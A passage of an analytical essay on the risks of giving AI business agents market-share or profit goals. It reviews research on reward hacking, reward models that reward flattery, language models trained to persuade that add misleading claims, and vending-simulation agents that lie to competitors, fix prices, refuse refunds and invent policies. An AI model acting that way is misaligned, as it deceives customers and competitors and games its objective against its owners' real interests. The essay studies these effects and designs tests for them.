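Ashton tentatively suggests that DQN learns from a memory of past experiences that doesn't record whether the dog has just pressed the button, so genuine and faked high readings get mixed together. Suppose a quarter of the high readings in the memory came from the button. Going out without a coat after a high reading would then seem to be worth 3.8 points, three-quarters of the true figure for genuine readings. Pressing the button would seem to be worth 2.8 points after its one-point penalty, which is more than the coat. A2C may avoid this mistake because it learns only from its current strategy. Ashton did not test either explanation.

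In business terms, the pressure is the company's quality, the barometer is its market share and the button is a discount. The comparison slightly understates the value of discounts, because a larger share may have some direct effect on profit, while the button has none on the weather. But the dog's reward was for the real goal, and DQN still pursued the correlate. An AI agent told to maximise profit could likewise pursue share if it learned from business records that don't show how each company gained its share. Adding that information to the records would help.

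A modern language model that had read a description of the button would presumably leave it alone. But no one can give the model an equally clear description of how market share affects profit, because researchers still disagree about that.

### Confounded rewards and correlated proxies

Reward models, which automatically grade language models' answers, have the same problem. They are trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and can reward flattery as well as length, as Yang, Yang and colleagues explain in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026).

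Their remedy divides the reward model's internal description of an answer into two parts, only one of which affects the score. Training adjusts the division until a second predictor can't predict people's preferences from the other part. On mathematical and conversational tasks, this made the reward model more accurate and less sensitive to length and flattery.

It is less clear that this would work for market share. The method learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so a company that trained an agent on its industry's past results would face the same difficulty as the PIMS researchers.

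Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead accept that the proxy is flawed and ask how far an agent can safely pursue it. They start from some ordinary way of behaving, such as the way human managers run their businesses, under which the proxy and the true goal have a correlation of *r*. Reward hacking occurs when an agent that pursues the proxy achieves less of the true goal than ordinary behaviour would have. They prove that:

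Gain in the true goal ≥ *r* × *G* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*D* − *G*²)

Here *G* is how much the agent raises the proxy, and both gains are in standard deviations. *D* measures how unusual the agent's behaviour is. It is the variance of the ratio of how often the agent does each thing to how often ordinary managers do it. *D* is at least *G*².

Suppose the correlation between share and profit is 0.45, about the highest value consistent with Ravenscraft's data, and an agent raises share by one standard deviation. If the agent departs from ordinary behaviour as little as possible, *D* is 1 and profit must rise by at least 0.45 standard deviations. At a *D* of 1.25, the guaranteed gain is almost zero. At a *D* of 2, profit could fall by as much as 0.44 standard deviations. If the agent does things that ordinary managers never do, there is no guaranteed minimum for the change in profit.

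This is a worst case, and a share-seeking agent might do much better. The correlation in the formula also applies to managers' decisions, which a survey of businesses can only approximate. But the formula quantifies how quickly the protection from a past correlation disappears once an agent gains share in unusual ways. Liu and colleagues trained agents to maximise a guarantee of this kind. In five simulated environments, these agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with an earlier method that also discouraged unusual behaviour.

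### Training models to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded language models for something very close to market share. In their sales task, a model read the Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote competing one-paragraph pitches for it. Twenty simulated shoppers, each a copy of GPT-4o-mini playing its own character, chose which product to buy. Training then made the model more likely to write pitches like the one most shoppers had chosen. In two similar tasks, models wrote campaign statements for congressional candidates and social-media posts about news articles. The models were instructed to stay faithful to the source material.

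El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, then had each trained model compete with its original version on new material. They used GPT-4o to check the messages for misleading sales claims and figures that were not in the source. The table shows the results for one of their two training methods, in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

| Task | Model | Audience choices won, above 50% | Problem | Before training | After training |
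|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 points | Misleading claims | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 points | Misleading claims | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 points | Invented figures | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 points | Invented figures | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 points | Invented figures | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 points | Invented figures | 7.78% | 5.53% |

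The problem grew in five of the six cases. For instance, one trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description did not mention.

The result for sales is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The 14 per cent rise is an increase from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of Llama's pitches, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times. It flagged 1.76, 2.54 and 2.54 per cent of the original model's pitches and 2.73, 2.54 and 2.54 per cent of the trained model's, so most of the increase depends on one unusually low figure for the original model.

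El and Zou repeated the experiment with shoppers defined only by characteristics such as age, education and income. The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose from 2.44 to 3.58 per cent. All three counts after training were higher than any of the counts before, which is better evidence of a real increase. With the same kind of audience, however, invented figures in the election statements did not increase on average.

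The training also made the pitches more persuasive to real people. In 925 choices, 38 participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch 56.2 per cent of the time. The extra misleading claims can't explain much of that advantage. Even if all three extra misleading pitches per thousand had won over every shopper, the model's share of choices would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points. Most of the gain must have come from better writing, or from exaggeration that GPT-4o did not flag.

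With two sellers and one purchase per shopper, the fraction of choices won equals unit share, so the sales task is the most direct evidence on what happens when people train an AI to gain share. It doesn't show that share is a worse goal than profit. The simulation had no prices, costs or refunds, and if price and cost are fixed, a seller that wanted profit would also try to win as many customers as possible. The two goals would differ if buyers could return a watch case that turned out not to be silicone.

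### Running a business with and without competitors

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied more capable models over a much longer task. It used Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation from the AI safety company Andon Labs in which typically four agents run competing vending machines for a year. Each agent starts with $500, buys stock, sets prices and can email the others. Twelve of the models also had results from a version with no competitors. Their average profit was $3,076 alone and $1,447 with competitors, and nine of the twelve earned less with competitors.

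The drop in profit isn't evidence that the agents cared about winning, because sellers who share customers would normally earn less. Unlike in the Big Guys experiment, the competitors changed the market itself and not just what the agents could see. The goal was profit in both versions. Li and colleagues measured misconduct in emails between competitors, so they didn't compare it between the two versions.

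Of the 2,583 emails, 12.6 per cent contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. About two-thirds of these were false factual claims, many of which could have been mistakes. Records of the agents' reasoning were available for 218 of the flagged emails. A bad intention was confirmed in 33 of them, but in none of the 131 that made false claims. The true numbers may be higher, because the records were only summaries. If the false claims were mistakes, they were often avoidable, since in 73 per cent of those about payments the agent had looked at its bank records within the previous simulated day.

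An agent was more likely to send a competitor a misleading or otherwise improper email if that competitor had recently sent it one. The models that earned the most on their own behaved no better or worse than the others.

About a fifth of the flagged emails involved collusion, usually over prices. Collusion can raise profit, but an agent whose goal is market share has a reason to undercut the agreed prices. Switching an agent between the two goals might therefore change the kind of misconduct without reducing it, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

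### Whether a profit goal is safer

An owner who distrusts market share as a goal could ask an AI agent for profit instead. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes a study of agents given that goal. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs and had 20 models run simulated vending machines, some alone and some in groups of four. The instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

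Agents refused refunds by calling defects normal variation, invented company policies to avoid accepting returns, and fixed prices. Three of them formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which ended when one member caught another undercutting the agreed prices. The agents also had to pay for their own computing time, so some stopped considering refund requests.

Soltes told the Gazette that the misconduct was deliberate. Li and colleagues, who drew on records from the same simulation, could confirm intent in only a minority of cases. The two findings are compatible because refusing a customer's refund is a different act from making a false claim to a competitor, and most of the cases in which Li and colleagues confirmed intent involved collusion. Because their data overlap, the studies are not independent evidence.

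The problem persists in newer models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record in the vending simulation while fabricating supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

These agents all had the same goal, so their behaviour doesn't show what effect the profit instruction had. Eric So varied the instruction in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026). In 3,600 trials, eight models acted as financial assistants to a fictional maker of cleaning products and reviewed documents containing an ambiguous warning. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the company's safety coordinator pointed out that the number was still below the threshold for telling the board.

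Some trials added a paragraph that made profit the primary objective, while warning against both needless alarms and missed risks. The models recommended telling the board in 60.5 per cent of these trials, compared with 74.4 per cent without the paragraph, and were 6.8 percentage points more likely to accept the reassuring interpretation. They noticed the risk almost every time with or without the profit goal, but with it they more often found a financial reason to dismiss the risk. OpenAI's o4-mini shifted by about 21 points and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly at all, so the choice of model can matter more than the wording.

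In this experiment, So chose documents on which a competent person could reasonably decide either way, so a reassuring answer was not necessarily wrong. Every model warned of clear dangers, such as an immediate fire risk, whatever its goal. The experiment shows that a profit goal can sway a close decision, which is a milder problem than the price-fixing in the vending simulations.

A follow-up with four of the models compared different goals, with 360 trials for each. The figures show how much more often the models accepted the reassuring interpretation with each goal than with no goal.

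| Goal | Change |
|---|---|
| Maximise growth | +9.7 points |
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 points |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 points |
| Use sound business judgement | +7.2 points |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 points |
| Safety only | +0.6 points |

The difference between growth and profit could easily be due to chance. Growth is also an imperfect stand-in for market share, since a firm that grows by 10 per cent in a market growing by 20 per cent is losing share. The models were reviewing safety documents, so the results don't show whether a growth goal would lead them to set unprofitable prices. For an owner, the more useful finding may be that even "sound business judgement" had nearly as large an effect as profit, so choosing gentler words for a commercial goal would probably not help much.

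### How well agents run a company

An agent may also fail to make a profit because it isn't good enough at business. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested this by putting models in charge of a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Each model started with $1 million and no customers. It set prices, bought advertising, paid for research and negotiated with large clients, and its score was the cash it had at the end.

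Most of the models struggled to avoid bankruptcy. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than $1 million, and even their best runs fell short of a simple rule-based program. The benchmark dates from June 2026 and stronger models have appeared since, so these results probably understate what agents can do now.

Early market share in the simulation was a poor guide to how a company would develop. Claude Opus 4.8 at first built a larger customer base than Claude Fable 5, but lost every customer partway through. Claude Fable 5 kept its smaller customer base to the end.

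The benchmark also suggests a practical argument for giving agents a market share goal. Spending on research or advertising reduces cash at once but brings in revenue later, and mistakes may show up only when customers leave. An agent that has trouble with such delays might learn faster from market share, which often responds quickly. But share responds just as quickly to a discount that loses money.

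Another reason Chen and colleagues built CEO-Bench is that the language model playing the suppliers in Vending-Bench can reward an agent for unrealistic promises that a real supplier would ignore. The vending studies may therefore exaggerate how much agents gain from dishonesty. In CEO-Bench, explicit rules determine almost everything that happens.

### A test of share against profit

None of these studies compared a market-share goal with a profit goal in otherwise identical agents. El and Zou rewarded something close to market share but had no profit condition. The vending studies gave agents only a profit goal, and So's study compared profit with growth on a task that involved no customers. The claim that a market-share goal would lead an AI agent to sacrifice more profit is therefore an inference from research on people and companies and from Ashton's toy problem.

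A rule-based simulation like CEO-Bench could test it directly. Copies of the same model would run the same company against the same competitors, with only the goal changed. One group would be told to maximise total profit over five simulated years, and another to maximise revenue share at the end of the fifth. A third would be told to "do the best you can", the instruction that led people to price aggressively in the experiment by Keil and colleagues.

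The researchers could also set the direct effect of share on profit, which PIMS researchers could only estimate. In some simulated markets, a larger share would lower costs or attract more customers. In others, share and profit would rise together only because better products raise both. If the share-seeking agents earned less than the profit-seeking ones only in the second kind of market, causal Goodhart would be the likely explanation. If they also earned less in the first kind, they would probably be paying too much for share.

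The researchers could repeat Ashton's test in a more realistic setting by giving every agent records of past businesses in which share and profit were strongly correlated. They would then see whether agents told to maximise profit also started taking losses to gain share.

The comparison has to count benefits that arrive slowly, or an agent that had built a valuable market position would look like a failure. After the five years, every company could pass to the same profit-seeking manager for another five, and each agent's result would include the later profits. In half of the markets, the competitors should know the agent's goal, since strategic delegation depends on their knowing it.

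Researchers should fix the boundary of the market in advance and ask each agent to report its own share. A share-seeking agent that narrowed its market to premium kettles would then be easy to spot. Researchers should also check every group in the same way for false claims, refused refunds and collusion.

Reliably comparing misconduct under different goals would take a fairly large experiment. The margin of error in Li and colleagues' estimate of 12.6 per cent implies that the misconduct rate had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across simulated years. With that much variation, researchers would need roughly 50 simulated years for each goal to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

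A cheaper first step would be to give models the Big Guys pricing problem with different instructions, showing the competitor's profits to some and hiding them from others. Any model that chose the low price would give up profit. Researchers would have to change the story and the figures, since descriptions of the original experiment may be in a model's training data.
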